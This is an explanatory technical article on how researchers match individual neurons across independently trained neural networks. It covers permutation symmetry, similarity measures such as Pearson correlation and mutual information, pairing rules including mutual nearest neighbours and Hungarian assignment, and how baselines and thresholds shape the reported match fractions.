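# Matching Individual Neurons Between Independently Trained Networks: Similarity Measures, Pairing Rules and Baselines

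## What does it mean to match a neuron in one network to a neuron in another?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number. It multiplies every number arriving from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function. For neuron $j$ this gives

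$$h_j(x) = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, $w_j$ the neuron's incoming weights, $b_j$ its bias and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result, $h_j(x)$, is the neuron's activation on that input. The next layer multiplies it by the neuron's outgoing weights. Incoming weights therefore settle which inputs make a neuron active, and outgoing weights settle what follows from its being active.

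A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output after the nonlinearity. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, a neuron is a whole channel, meaning one set of weights with a separate activation at each position. In language models, the neurons are in the feed-forward part of each block, and each neuron has a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). The medium-sized version of GPT-2 has 98,304 of these neurons.

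Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors. The seed is the number that fixes those random weights, and usually also the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares language models of five sizes, with ten seeds at each size and everything else the same. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the fifty runs. But models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately in their answers to the same multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

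Two training runs can score the same and still differ, which raises the question of how much the networks differ internally. Matching a neuron in network A to a neuron in network B means claiming that the two respond to the same inputs in the same way. Some researchers want such matches for interpretability. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) expected neurons that recur across seeds to be the ones with a single readable meaning. Others want to merge networks, and Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging* that averaging the weights of two networks destroys what both have learned if their neurons do not line up. Published estimates of how many neurons match range from about 1% to over 80%, even though the studies appear to ask the same question.

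### Why the numbering carries no information

Suppose a layer has two neurons, which receive inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and feed one output. Neuron 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and has outgoing weight 3. Neuron 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ and has outgoing weight −2. On the input (5, 2) the activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 3·3 − 2·1 = 7.

If we swap the two neurons, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together, the activations become 1 and 3, and the output is still −2·1 + 3·3 = 7. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every input because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. If we swap only the incoming weights and biases, the output becomes 3·1 − 2·3 = −3.

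Crisostomi gives the general argument in one line. Let $W_1$ hold a layer's incoming weights, $W_2$ its outgoing weights, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Since $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before it is the same as reordering after it, and

$$W_2 P^\top \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^\top P\, \sigma(W_1 x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x).$$

A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such orderings, which is roughly $10^{150}$ for a layer of 96 neurons. The total for a network is the product of the counts for its hidden layers. Only the input and output layers have a fixed order, which is set by pixel positions and category labels.

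Without a nonlinearity, one could replace a layer's neurons with any invertible mixture of themselves and let the next layer undo the mixing (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). A single neuron would then be no more special than any other direction in the layer. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately allows far fewer changes that preserve the network's function. The neurons can still be reordered, and some nonlinearities allow other changes, such as multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), these are the only such changes for simple feed-forward networks with generic weights. This is a reason to think that individual neurons are worth comparing, but whether training aligns anything meaningful with them is an empirical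 question.

In one small network, the random starting weights are known to decide which neuron ends up with which job. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 23 (that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 23). After training, each neuron's weights followed a cosine wave with one of eleven possible frequencies. Within each neuron, the frequency component that started largest, and with its incoming and outgoing weights most closely aligned, outgrew the others. Neuron 7 could therefore have frequency 3 in one run and frequency 9 in the next, and nothing in training would make the two runs agree. Large networks are much messier, but they also start from random weights, and ordinary training does not reward any particular order of neurons.

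### Why reordering may not be enough

When two networks are trained separately, a neuron in one can lack a partner in the other, and this can happen in several ways. If network B were just network A with its neurons reordered, every neuron in A would have a perfect partner in B, and the only problem would be finding it.

The simplest reason a neuron may have no match is that the networks learned different features, a feature being some property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Modular addition is an example. He and colleagues' network used all eleven frequencies, but McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks use far fewer if they have an additional hidden layer or learn their own encoding of the inputs. Earlier experiments with learned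 encodings had found three to seven. With modulus 59 there are 29 frequencies to choose from, so two networks can learn different sets and both add correctly. A neuron with frequency 5 then has no partner in a network that never learned that frequency. McCracken and colleagues nevertheless argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, so a missing neuron match is weak evidence that two networks solve a task in unrelated ways.

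*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models that differed only in seed. The models agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they were further apart after training than before it. If the predictions differ there, presumably some of the features behind them do too.

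Two networks can also represent the same feature with different numbers of neurons. To explain some poor matches they saw, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) hypothesize in *Convergent Learning* that one image network might use six neurons to cover the range of human faces while another uses five. If no neuron may have two partners, one of the six ends up paired with an almost unrelated neuron.

Superposition can also prevent individual neurons from matching. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions standing for different features overlap. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated features, and another network may combine the same features differently. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also look mixed when the feature directions don't overlap, if those directions aren't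 aligned with individual neurons. In either case, both networks may represent the same features even though no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) base their account of matching on the assumption that a neuron mostly devoted to one widely shared feature will reappear in other networks, while a neuron that mixes many features mixes them in a way specific to its own network.

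A low match count can't by itself show whether two networks have learned different things or the same things stored differently.

### From activations to a match fraction

The usual procedure for estimating how many neurons match has six steps.

1. Run the same inputs, the probe data, through both networks and record every neuron's activations. The list of one neuron's outputs over all the probe data is its activation vector.
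2. Compare each activation vector in network A with each one in network B, usually by correlation. The results fill a similarity matrix, whose entry $(i, j)$ is the similarity of neuron $i$ in A to neuron $j$ in B.
3. Apply a pairing rule, which turns the matrix into a list of proposed partners.
4. Work out a baseline, meaning the similarity to expect when there is no real counterpart, and subtract it or compare against it.
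5. Set a threshold above which a pair counts as a match.
6. Report the match fraction, the share of neurons that pass.

Each of these steps is a choice, and a made-up example with three neurons per network is enough to show how much can hang on it. Suppose step 2 gives these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

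For the same two networks, A and B, the fraction of neurons in A that match a neuron in B depends on the pairing rule, the baseline and the threshold. Suppose A has three neurons, whose highest similarities to any neuron in B are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. If neurons in A can share a partner and the threshold is 0.5, two of the three match. If they can't share, A1 keeps B1, A2's best remaining similarity is 0.3, and only one of the three matches. If sharing is allowed but a baseline of 0.2 is subtracted, the scores drop to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and again only one matches, this time because the baseline puts A2 below the threshold. With sharing, no baseline and a threshold of 0.3, all three match.

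Studies differ at nearly every step. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text as probe data, let neurons share partners, and averaged each neuron's best correlation over four other seeds. As a baseline, they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. They counted a neuron as universal if more than 0.5 was left, but conceded that there is "no principled threshold". Dravid and colleagues used about 10 million tokens for language models and 50,000 computer-generated images for vision models. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match, and they set no threshold because this rule decides which pairs to keep. As a baseline, they ran the whole procedure on untrained networks to see how many pairs turned up.

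These choices can change conclusions as well as totals. Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT2-medium than in the smaller GPT2-small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the drop could come from the baseline, if the amount subtracted grows faster with model size than the real correlations do. The two percentages alone are not enough to determine whether this happened.

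Crisostomi describes a method that matches neurons without activations by comparing the weights of the two networks directly, so it needs no probe data. However, reordering one layer changes the weights of the next, so the layers can't be matched separately, and finding the best ordering for all of them at once is computationally intractable in general. Matching by activations makes each layer a separate problem with an efficient exact solution, but the result depends on the choice of inputs.

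### The 2015 experiment

Much of this procedure comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Gurnee and colleagues name as an influence. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers, each from different random starting weights. The classifiers were based on AlexNet, an influential network from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8), in which every neuron receives input from the whole preceding layer. The original AlexNet was split across two processors, so some of its channels connected to only half of the preceding layer. Li and colleagues removed this split because it would have built groups of neurons into the design, and they wanted to see only the grouping that training produces.

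The networks learned to sort photographs from the 2012 ImageNet challenge into 1,000 categories. On the challenge's validation images, they put the right category first 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the time, against 59.3% for the original AlexNet. If one network had been much worse than another, a neuron without a partner might only have meant that the worse network had learned less. That explanation is unlikely here because the best and worst networks differed by only 0.19 percentage points.

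Li and colleagues used the same validation images as probe data. For every neuron in the seven layers from conv1 to fc7, they computed the mean and standard deviation of its activations, then the correlations between pairs of neurons in the same layer, both within one network and between two. In convolutional layers, each position in the image counted as a separate observation, so conv1 gave 55 × 55, or 3,025, observations per image. The similarity matrix is 96 × 96 for conv1 and 4,096 × 4,096 for fc6 and fc7. They chose correlation because it ignores the scale of a neuron's activations. This is sensible because a ReLU neuron's scale can change without affecting the network's output. As a check, they repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

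The 2015 study never compared neurons across layers, so a feature that one network computes in conv3 and another in conv4 counts as unmatched. Gurnee and colleagues and Dravid and colleagues both search the entire other network for each neuron's match.

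## How is the similarity between two neurons measured?

Most studies compare two neurons by the Pearson correlation of their activation vectors. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the two activations rise and fall together across the probe data. If the neurons have activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ on the same $n$ inputs, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, then

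$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

The numerator is large when both neurons are above their own averages on the same inputs. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of how much each neuron varies.

Suppose neuron A has activations 0, 0, 1, 4, 0 on five inputs and neuron B has 0, 2, 2, 6, 0. The means are 1 and 2. Multiplying the two neurons' deviations from their means on each input gives 2, 0, 0, 12 and 2, which add up to 16. The squared deviations add up to 12 for A and 24 for B, so the correlation is 16/√(12 × 24), or about 0.94. Three quarters of the numerator comes from the fourth input, where both neurons are most active.

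If we multiply all of B's activations by 10 and add 5, the correlation is still 0.94. The next layer could undo both changes by adjusting its weights and bias. But if we reverse the sign of B's activations, the correlation becomes −0.94. Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues both look for the highest correlation, not the one furthest from zero, so a neuron that goes quiet exactly when A becomes active can't be A's match. The two neurons carry much the same information, but anyone labelling them would give them opposite labels.

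Correlation also misses relationships that aren't roughly linear. If one neuron has activations 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and another has 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 on the same five inputs, the first neuron's activation determines the second's, yet their correlation is zero.

### Computing billions of correlations

Comparing two copies of GPT2-medium takes 98,304², or about 9.7 billion, correlations. For the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, storing the activations of both networks at four bytes each would take about 79 terabytes. (Their paper puts it at 36 petabytes, which looks like a slip: the table of neuron pairs takes 36 gigabytes.)

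They avoided storing the activations by rewriting the formula. With $S_{xy}$ for the sum of the products $x_i y_i$, and $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$ for the two sums of squares, it becomes

$$\rho = \frac{S_{xy} - n\,\bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{\sqrt{(S_{xx} - n\,\bar{x}^2)(S_{yy} - n\,\bar{y}^2)}}.$$

Everything on the right is a sum or a mean, so a program can update it batch by batch and then discard the activations. In the example above, the products add up to 26, and subtracting 5 × 1 × 2 leaves 16, as before. For two whole networks, the program keeps four lists of 98,304 numbers (a mean and a sum of squares for every neuron in each network) and one table with the sum of products for every pair. The memory needed doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

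The calculation is still large. Each token adds 9.7 billion products to the table, or nearly 10¹⁸ over the whole dataset. A processor doing ten trillion multiply-and-add steps per second would need about 27 hours for one pair of networks. Gurnee and colleagues compared one network with four others, then repeated the comparison for their baseline. For larger networks, storing the table also becomes difficult. The largest networks that Dravid and colleagues compared have about 2 million neurons, and a full table for two of them would take around 16 terabytes.

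### Mutual information

Mutual information is a measure of dependence that works for relations of any shape. It is the amount that knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability that the first neuron has value $a$ while the second has value $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the probabilities of each value separately. If the neurons are independent, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)p(b)$ everywhere and the sum is zero. Mutual information is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the pair above with zero correlation, it is about 1.05 nats, which is all the uncertainty about the second neuron.

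The probabilities have to be estimated from a finite sample. Li and colleagues drew 60,000 activations at random and sorted each neuron's values into bins, each holding 5% of them. They added a bin for everything up to 10⁻⁶, because ReLU neurons are exactly zero on many inputs. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* explains that, for roughly bell-shaped data, bins with equal shares of the data have an advantage over bins of equal width, because the outermost equal-width bins contain too few samples to give reliable probabilities.

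Even with good bins, the estimate comes out too high. Two neurons with 21 bins each have 441 possible combinations. If the neurons were independent and used all their bins equally, 60,000 samples would put about 136 in each combination, give or take about 12 by chance. This unevenness would raise the estimate even though the neurons share no information. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same upward bias in recordings from brains. The bias shrinks as the sample grows and increases with the number of bins.

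A standard correction gives its approximate size. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty, comes out too low by about $(K-1)/2N$ when $N$ samples fall into $K$ occupied bins, as *Measurement Entropy and Conditional Information in Time-Reversed Young Interferometry* sets out for photon counts. Mutual information is the entropy of the first neuron plus that of the second, minus the entropy of the two together. If both neurons have $K$ bins and all $K^2$ combinations occur, the errors combine to

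$$\frac{(K^2-1) - 2(K-1)}{2N} = \frac{(K-1)^2}{2N}.$$

With 21 bins and 60,000 samples, the bias is 400/120,000, or about 0.0033 nats. It is smaller for neurons that are usually silent. If both neurons are zero on 80% of inputs, each uses only about five bins, and the bias falls to roughly 0.00013 nats.

These amounts are small compared with the roughly 3 nats that two identical neurons with 20 equal bins would share. For two jointly normal variables, 0.0033 nats corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. With only 5,000 samples, the bias would be 0.04 nats, as much as a true correlation of 0.28 would produce, and weak matches would be hard to tell from noise.

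Li and colleagues then repeated their matching with mutual information. Seven of the eight best pairs among conv1's 96 neurons stayed the same, and they concluded that correlation is an adequate measure. But this is a weak test, because the eight best pairs have correlations near 1 and almost any sensible measure would pick them. Conv1 is also the layer where their networks matched best. The two measures are more likely to disagree about pairs with middling correlations, which determine whether a match fraction is high or low.

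### Rare, large activations

The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose that on 99% of inputs two neurons vary independently of each other, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the remaining 1%, both jump to 10. Their correlation is 0.5. If they jump to 20 instead, the correlation is 0.8, although the other 99% are unchanged.

Spearman correlation ranks each neuron's activations and correlates the ranks. For the same two neurons, it is about 0.03 whether the jump is to 10 or to 20. Their mutual information, computed with 20 equal bins, is about 0.01 nats, compared with 0.14 nats for two normal variables with a correlation of 0.5.

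If a neuron exists to detect one rare feature, Pearson correlation may be right to depend mostly on the 1% of inputs where the neuron responds strongly, since the small fluctuations elsewhere may be noise. But the correlation alone can't distinguish two neurons that detect the same feature and differ only by noise from two that share a feature but also respond to different other features. Gurnee and colleagues raise the possibility that near-duplicate neurons inside a single network agree on a common feature while responding to different rarer ones.

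This affects which neurons count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues found that their universal neurons usually have negative values before the nonlinearity and occasionally very positive ones, while the values of other neurons mostly follow a bell curve. They interpret this as a sign that universal neurons respond to a single feature, and their inspection of individual neurons supports this. But a few large shared activations are also the easiest way to get a high Pearson correlation, so the measure probably favours such neurons to some extent.

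Special tokens are an extreme case. Gurnee and colleagues noticed 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. They excluded this token from the correlations, along with padding and line breaks, because a single input that carries no information about the text could otherwise have dominated these neurons' scores.

*DORA* (2022), a method for finding unusual neurons within a network, offers Spearman correlation as one of its measures because outliers affect it less than Pearson correlation. The choice affects what gets matched. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) scores image models by matching groups of their learned features to maps of biological identities in tissue. With Spearman correlation, the typical matched group was active on 5.1% of an identity's patches (small squares of the image), against 1.7% with Pearson.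 The groups matched with Pearson followed the hotspots of a map, while those matched with Spearman were broader. The score gap between models trained on tissue and models trained on ordinary photographs was 0.126 with Pearson and 0.072 with Spearman, though the ranking of the eleven models changed little. These differences may not be due to the correlation measure alone, since the Pearson version used only active patches and the Spearman version used all of them.

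### What goes into an activation vector

The measured similarity between two neurons can depend on whether their activations are taken before or after the nonlinearity. Suppose that before ReLU, neuron A has the values −4, −1, 2, 3 on four inputs and neuron B has −1, −4, 2, 3. Their correlation is 0.7. After ReLU, both have 0, 0, 2, 3, and the correlation is 1. The next layer receives the values after the nonlinearity, which is a good reason to prefer them when testing whether two neurons do the same job. The values before it also show how far an inactive neuron was from becoming active.

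*Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (Tatro, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared the measures by using each one to reorder one network's neurons to match another's. It then looked for a curve through the space of possible weights that connects the two networks without passing through ones that perform badly. Activations taken after the nonlinearity gave more accurate networks along the curve than activations taken before it. Correlation also did better than the plain distance between activation vectors, which depends on each neuron's scale. If the activations are standardized first, distance and correlation rank pairs in the same order. Every measure did better than no reordering. The test shows how useful each measure is for connecting networks, which is related to finding true counterparts but not the same.

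Another choice is whether to count each position in an image separately, as Li and colleagues did, or to average each channel over the whole image, which gives one number per image. A channel that responds to dogs' heads and one that responds to dogs' tails rarely respond at the same position, but their image averages rise and fall together because heads and tails tend to appear in the same photographs. Averaging therefore makes it easier to mistake two channels that detect different things in the same images for two that detect the same thing.

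The measured similarity also depends on the probe data. Suppose one neuron responds to French and another to any Romance language. They look identical on a mixture of English and French text, and only text in another Romance language, such as Spanish or Italian, would reveal the difference. If the probe data contain no Romance language, the correlation reflects only whatever else makes the two neurons vary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) define whether a learned feature recovers a true one relative to a stated distribution of inputs, based on how well the two agree on when they are active.

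Dravid and colleagues matched image generators with image recognizers, so they had the generator make the images, recorded its activations, and then passed the same images through the recognizer. The sample also has to be large enough. Tatro and colleagues got the same matching from 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In studies of language models, though, the number of probe tokens can still affect the number of matches found.

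### When the two models split text differently

Correlation requires the two activation vectors to have matching entries. Models that differ only in seed use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the tenth token of a text is the same for both. Models from different developers usually split text in different places, so the entries don't match.

To compare neurons across models with different tokenizers, Dravid and colleagues align the tokens by bytes, the units in which computers store text. They keep only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share. Suppose model A splits "lowest price" into "low", "est" and " price", while model B splits it into "lo", "west" and " price". A's tokens end after bytes 3, 6 and 12, and B's end after bytes 2, 6 and 12. The shared boundaries are 6 and 12, which leaves two spans, "lowest" and " price". They then average each neuron's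 activations over the tokens in each span. If a neuron in A has activation 2 on "low" and 4 on "est", its value for "lowest" is 3.

If a neuron in A responds only to the ending "est", averaging dilutes that response with the neuron's activation on "low". The more the two tokenizers' boundaries differ, the longer the spans get and the more detail is lost, so some neurons may look less similar than they are.

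Image models have the same problem when their patch sizes differ. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, a neuron has a 14 × 14 grid of activations in a model with 16-pixel patches and a 16 × 16 grid in one with 14-pixel patches. Dravid and colleagues enlarge the smaller grid to match the larger by interpolating between neighbouring values. They also drop tokens that don't correspond to any place in the image.

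### Why not compare the weights?

Comparing incoming weights requires no probe data, but it is unreliable because each weight corresponds to a neuron in the previous layer, and separately trained networks have those neurons in different orders. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has incoming weights (1, −1). If the previous layer of the other network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, the identical neuron has weights (−1, 1). The cosine similarity of the two lists of weights, which measures how closely their directions agree, is −1, the lowest possible score, even though the neurons compute the same function.

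Tatro and colleagues give the general rule. If $P_l$ reorders the neurons of layer $l$, that layer's weights $W_l$ become $P_l W_l P_{l-1}^\top$, so they also depend on the order of neurons in the previous layer. The first layer is the only exception, because its inputs are pixels, which are not reordered.

In ReLU networks, the scale of a neuron's weights is also arbitrary. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, argues that arbitrary order and scale make direct comparison of weights unreliable, and proposes comparing the sets of inputs on which two neurons are active. The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs that activate both neurons divided by the number that activate at least one. In this section's first example, A is active on two inputs and B on three, including both of A's, so the index is 2/3.

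An algorithm can try to correct for differences in the order and scale of neurons. But if the neurons in the two networks' previous layers have no one-to-one counterparts, no reordering makes the weights comparable. Activations avoid this problem because both networks receive the same inputs, so the same position in both activation vectors corresponds to the same input.

Language models allow a partial way around this. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied a neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that turns the model's final state into scores for possible next tokens. The result has one entry per token in the vocabulary, in the same order for every seed, and shows roughly which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. They used it to interpret neurons, but it could also be used to compare them, at least in late layers, where a neuron's effect on the output is most direct.

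Researchers who merge networks sometimes match neurons by their weights, and how well this works depends on the networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that activation matching typically works better, judged by how much the error rises on the straight line between two networks' weights after their neurons are reordered. Weight matching did as well for wide networks at the end of training. But in one experiment it failed to align networks before about 80 epochs (passes through the training data), and it also failed on networks with most of their connections removed, even where a good reordering was known to exist. However, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that the two methods gave almost the same results in its tests.

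Weights are a much better basis for comparison when both sides share a coordinate system. Sparse autoencoders, for example, re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary varies with the seed, so researchers have to match its entries between runs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) matched entries for seven dictionary-learning methods, once by the cosine similarity of the directions, which are weights, and once by each entry's average activation on each of 50,000 images. They then scored how consistent each method was across three seeds.

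The two ways of matching ranked the methods almost identically. Choi and colleagues call the rankings identical on all three of their measures, but in their numbers the second- and third-place methods swap positions on similarity of directions. The agreement is reassuring for dictionaries, but it doesn't carry over to neurons in separate networks. All these dictionaries describe the activations of one trained model, so a direction means the same thing in each. Rankings of averages can also agree while many individual pairs differ.

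The same results show that having similar weights does not guarantee similar behaviour, even when the weights share the same coordinates. When entries were matched by direction, the MP-SAE method ranked second of seven for similarity of directions (0.694) but sixth for correlation between the matched entries' activations (0.276).

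## How are neurons paired once every similarity is known?

Studies mostly use four pairing rules, and these can disagree even when the similarity matrix has only nine entries:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A1 and A2 both resemble B1. A1 has a good alternative in B2, but A2 doesn't, and A3 resembles nothing very closely. If a pair needs a similarity above 0.5 to count as a match, the rules give these results:

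| Rule | How it works | Pairs | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | Each neuron in A gets its most similar neuron in B | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2 | 2 of 3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A pair stays only if each neuron is the other's best match | A1–B1 | 1 of 3 |
| Greedy one-to-one | Pair off the two most similar neurons, then the two most similar of those left, and so on | A1–B1, A3–B2, A2–B3 | 1 of 3 |
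| Optimal one-to-one assignment | Choose the complete pairing with the highest total similarity | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 2 of 3 |

Best match and optimal assignment give the same fraction here, but they put A1 with different partners.

### Best match

Under the best-match rule, we take the largest entry in each row. A1 gets B1 (0.90), A2 also gets B1 (0.85), and A3 gets B2 (0.40). Li and colleagues call this semi-matching, a term from graph theory.

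No other rule can give network A a higher match fraction than best match at the same threshold. If another rule pairs a neuron in A with a partner whose similarity is above 0.5, that neuron's best match must also be above 0.5. Best match suits the question of whether B contains anything that behaves like a given neuron in A, and it makes no assumption about how many neurons in B do the same job.

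Letting neurons share a partner can overcount matches. If A has ten near-copies of a face detector and B has one, all ten count as matched, so a high match fraction could come from many neurons sharing a few partners. The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. Matching from A to B pairs all ten of A's face detectors, but matching from B to A pairs only one of them. In the table, choosing the best match in each column instead of each row pairs both B1 and B2 with A1, so the shared partner is now in A instead of B.

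Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, point out another problem with best-match pairing that matters when merging networks. If we rearrange B to line up with A by best match, its layer becomes B1, B1, B2. This copies B1 and drops B3, so the rearranged network may no longer compute what B computed. A one-to-one pairing only reorders B's neurons, so the network's function doesn't change.

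### Mutual nearest neighbours

This rule finds each neuron's best match in the other network and keeps only the pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. A1 and B1 meet this condition, so the rule pairs them. A2's best match is B1, but B1's is A1. A3's best match is B2, but B2's is also A1. A2 and A3 are therefore left without partners.

The rule allows a neuron to have no counterpart, which makes sense if networks learn some different features. But it undercounts matches when several neurons have the same function. A2 has a similarity of 0.85 with B1 and goes unmatched only because A1 is slightly more similar to B1.

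Being mutual doesn't make a pair similar, either. Two neurons with a similarity of 0.15 are mutual nearest neighbours if all their other similarities are lower. Suppose that a matrix for two layers of $N$ neurons contained nothing but independent random numbers. An entry gives a mutual pair if it is the largest of the $2N-1$ entries in its row and column, which has a probability of $1/(2N-1)$. With $N^2$ entries, the expected number of pairs is

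$$\frac{N^2}{2N-1} \approx \frac{N}{2}.$$

So about half of the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour by pure chance.

Similarities between actual neurons aren't independent, and Dravid and colleagues found only a marginal number of mutual pairs between untrained networks, with no steady increase as the networks got larger. One possible reason is hubs, candidates that are the nearest neighbour of many items but can each keep at most one pair. *CHORUS* (2026), a paper on decoding what people see from brain activity, describes a few in its own data. If untrained networks also contain hubs, the rule would find few pairs in them. Still, the calculation shows that the rule can't be relied on to remove chance pairs without a baseline or a threshold.

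Dravid and colleagues took the rule from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier paper with the same first author. That paper used a looser version, which kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five most similar neurons, so one neuron could have up to five partners. In the table above, if we keep pairs in which each neuron is among the other's top two, five of the nine possible pairs remain and every neuron in A has a partner.

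The 2023 paper compared image generators with image recognizers on 1,600 generated images, searching all layers. Because one network was expected to have several neurons for the same concept, the paper also matched the generator with itself and grouped neighbouring neurons. This typically produced about 50 concepts. That figure counts groups, so it can't be converted into a share of neurons that match. By 2026, Dravid and colleagues had tightened the default to a single nearest neighbour on each side.

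### Greedy one-to-one pairing

The greedy rule starts with the largest entry in the table, 0.90, and pairs A1 with B1. It then crosses out A1's row and B1's column. The largest entry left is 0.40, so it pairs A3 with B2. Only A2 and B3 remain, and they are paired with a similarity of 0.20. The total similarity is 1.50, and one pair is above the threshold.

Greedy pairing gives the same result as applying mutual nearest neighbours repeatedly to the neurons that remain. The largest remaining entry is also the largest in its row and column, so its two neurons are mutual nearest neighbours among those remaining. Greedy pairing therefore keeps every mutual pair and then adds pairs from the leftover neurons, and these pairs may be as weak as A2–B3.

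Greedy matching can't undo an early choice. Pairing A1 with B1 instead of B2 gains only 0.10, but it leaves A2 without its only good partner. If no similarity is negative, the greedy total is still at least half the highest possible total, because each greedy pair blocks at most two pairs of the best assignment, and neither is more similar than the greedy pair.

Some studies instead go through the neurons in a fixed order, giving each the best partner still free. The result then depends on how the neurons are numbered, which is arbitrary. In the table, the order A1, A2, A3 gives a total of 1.55, while starting with A2 gives 2.00.

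Uriot and Izzo used a greedy procedure for canonical correlation analysis, one of their two matching methods. This technique finds the weighted mixture of A's neurons and the weighted mixture of B's neurons that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. From each pair of mixtures, they paired the two neurons with the strongest positive relationship. If either already had a partner, they moved on to the next strongest.

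The word "greedy" can be misleading here because Li and colleagues describe best match as "row-wise greedy", and other papers also use the word for a rule that lets neurons share partners.

### Optimal one-to-one assignment

The optimal assignment considers all the pairs together. For two layers of $p$ neurons with similarities $s_{ij}$, it is the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{p} s_{i,\pi(i)}$$

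where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of neuron $i$. Three neurons allow six pairings, and their totals in the example are 0.50, 1.10, 1.35, 1.50, 1.55 and 2.00. The winner pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3.

Crisostomi arrives at the same problem by looking for the order of B's neurons that brings the two networks' activations closest together. The squared distance between two activation vectors $a$ and $b$ is $|a|^2 + |b|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b$. Reordering changes which $a$ is paired with which $b$ but not the sum of the squared lengths, so the order with the smallest total squared distance is the one with the largest total of dot products. If the activations are standardized first, the dot products are proportional to the correlations.

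A real layer has too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. Kutomanov credits it to Harold Kuhn, who developed it in 1955 from earlier work by the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry. The algorithm minimizes total cost, so we first subtract each similarity from the largest one, 0.90, which turns high similarities into low costs.

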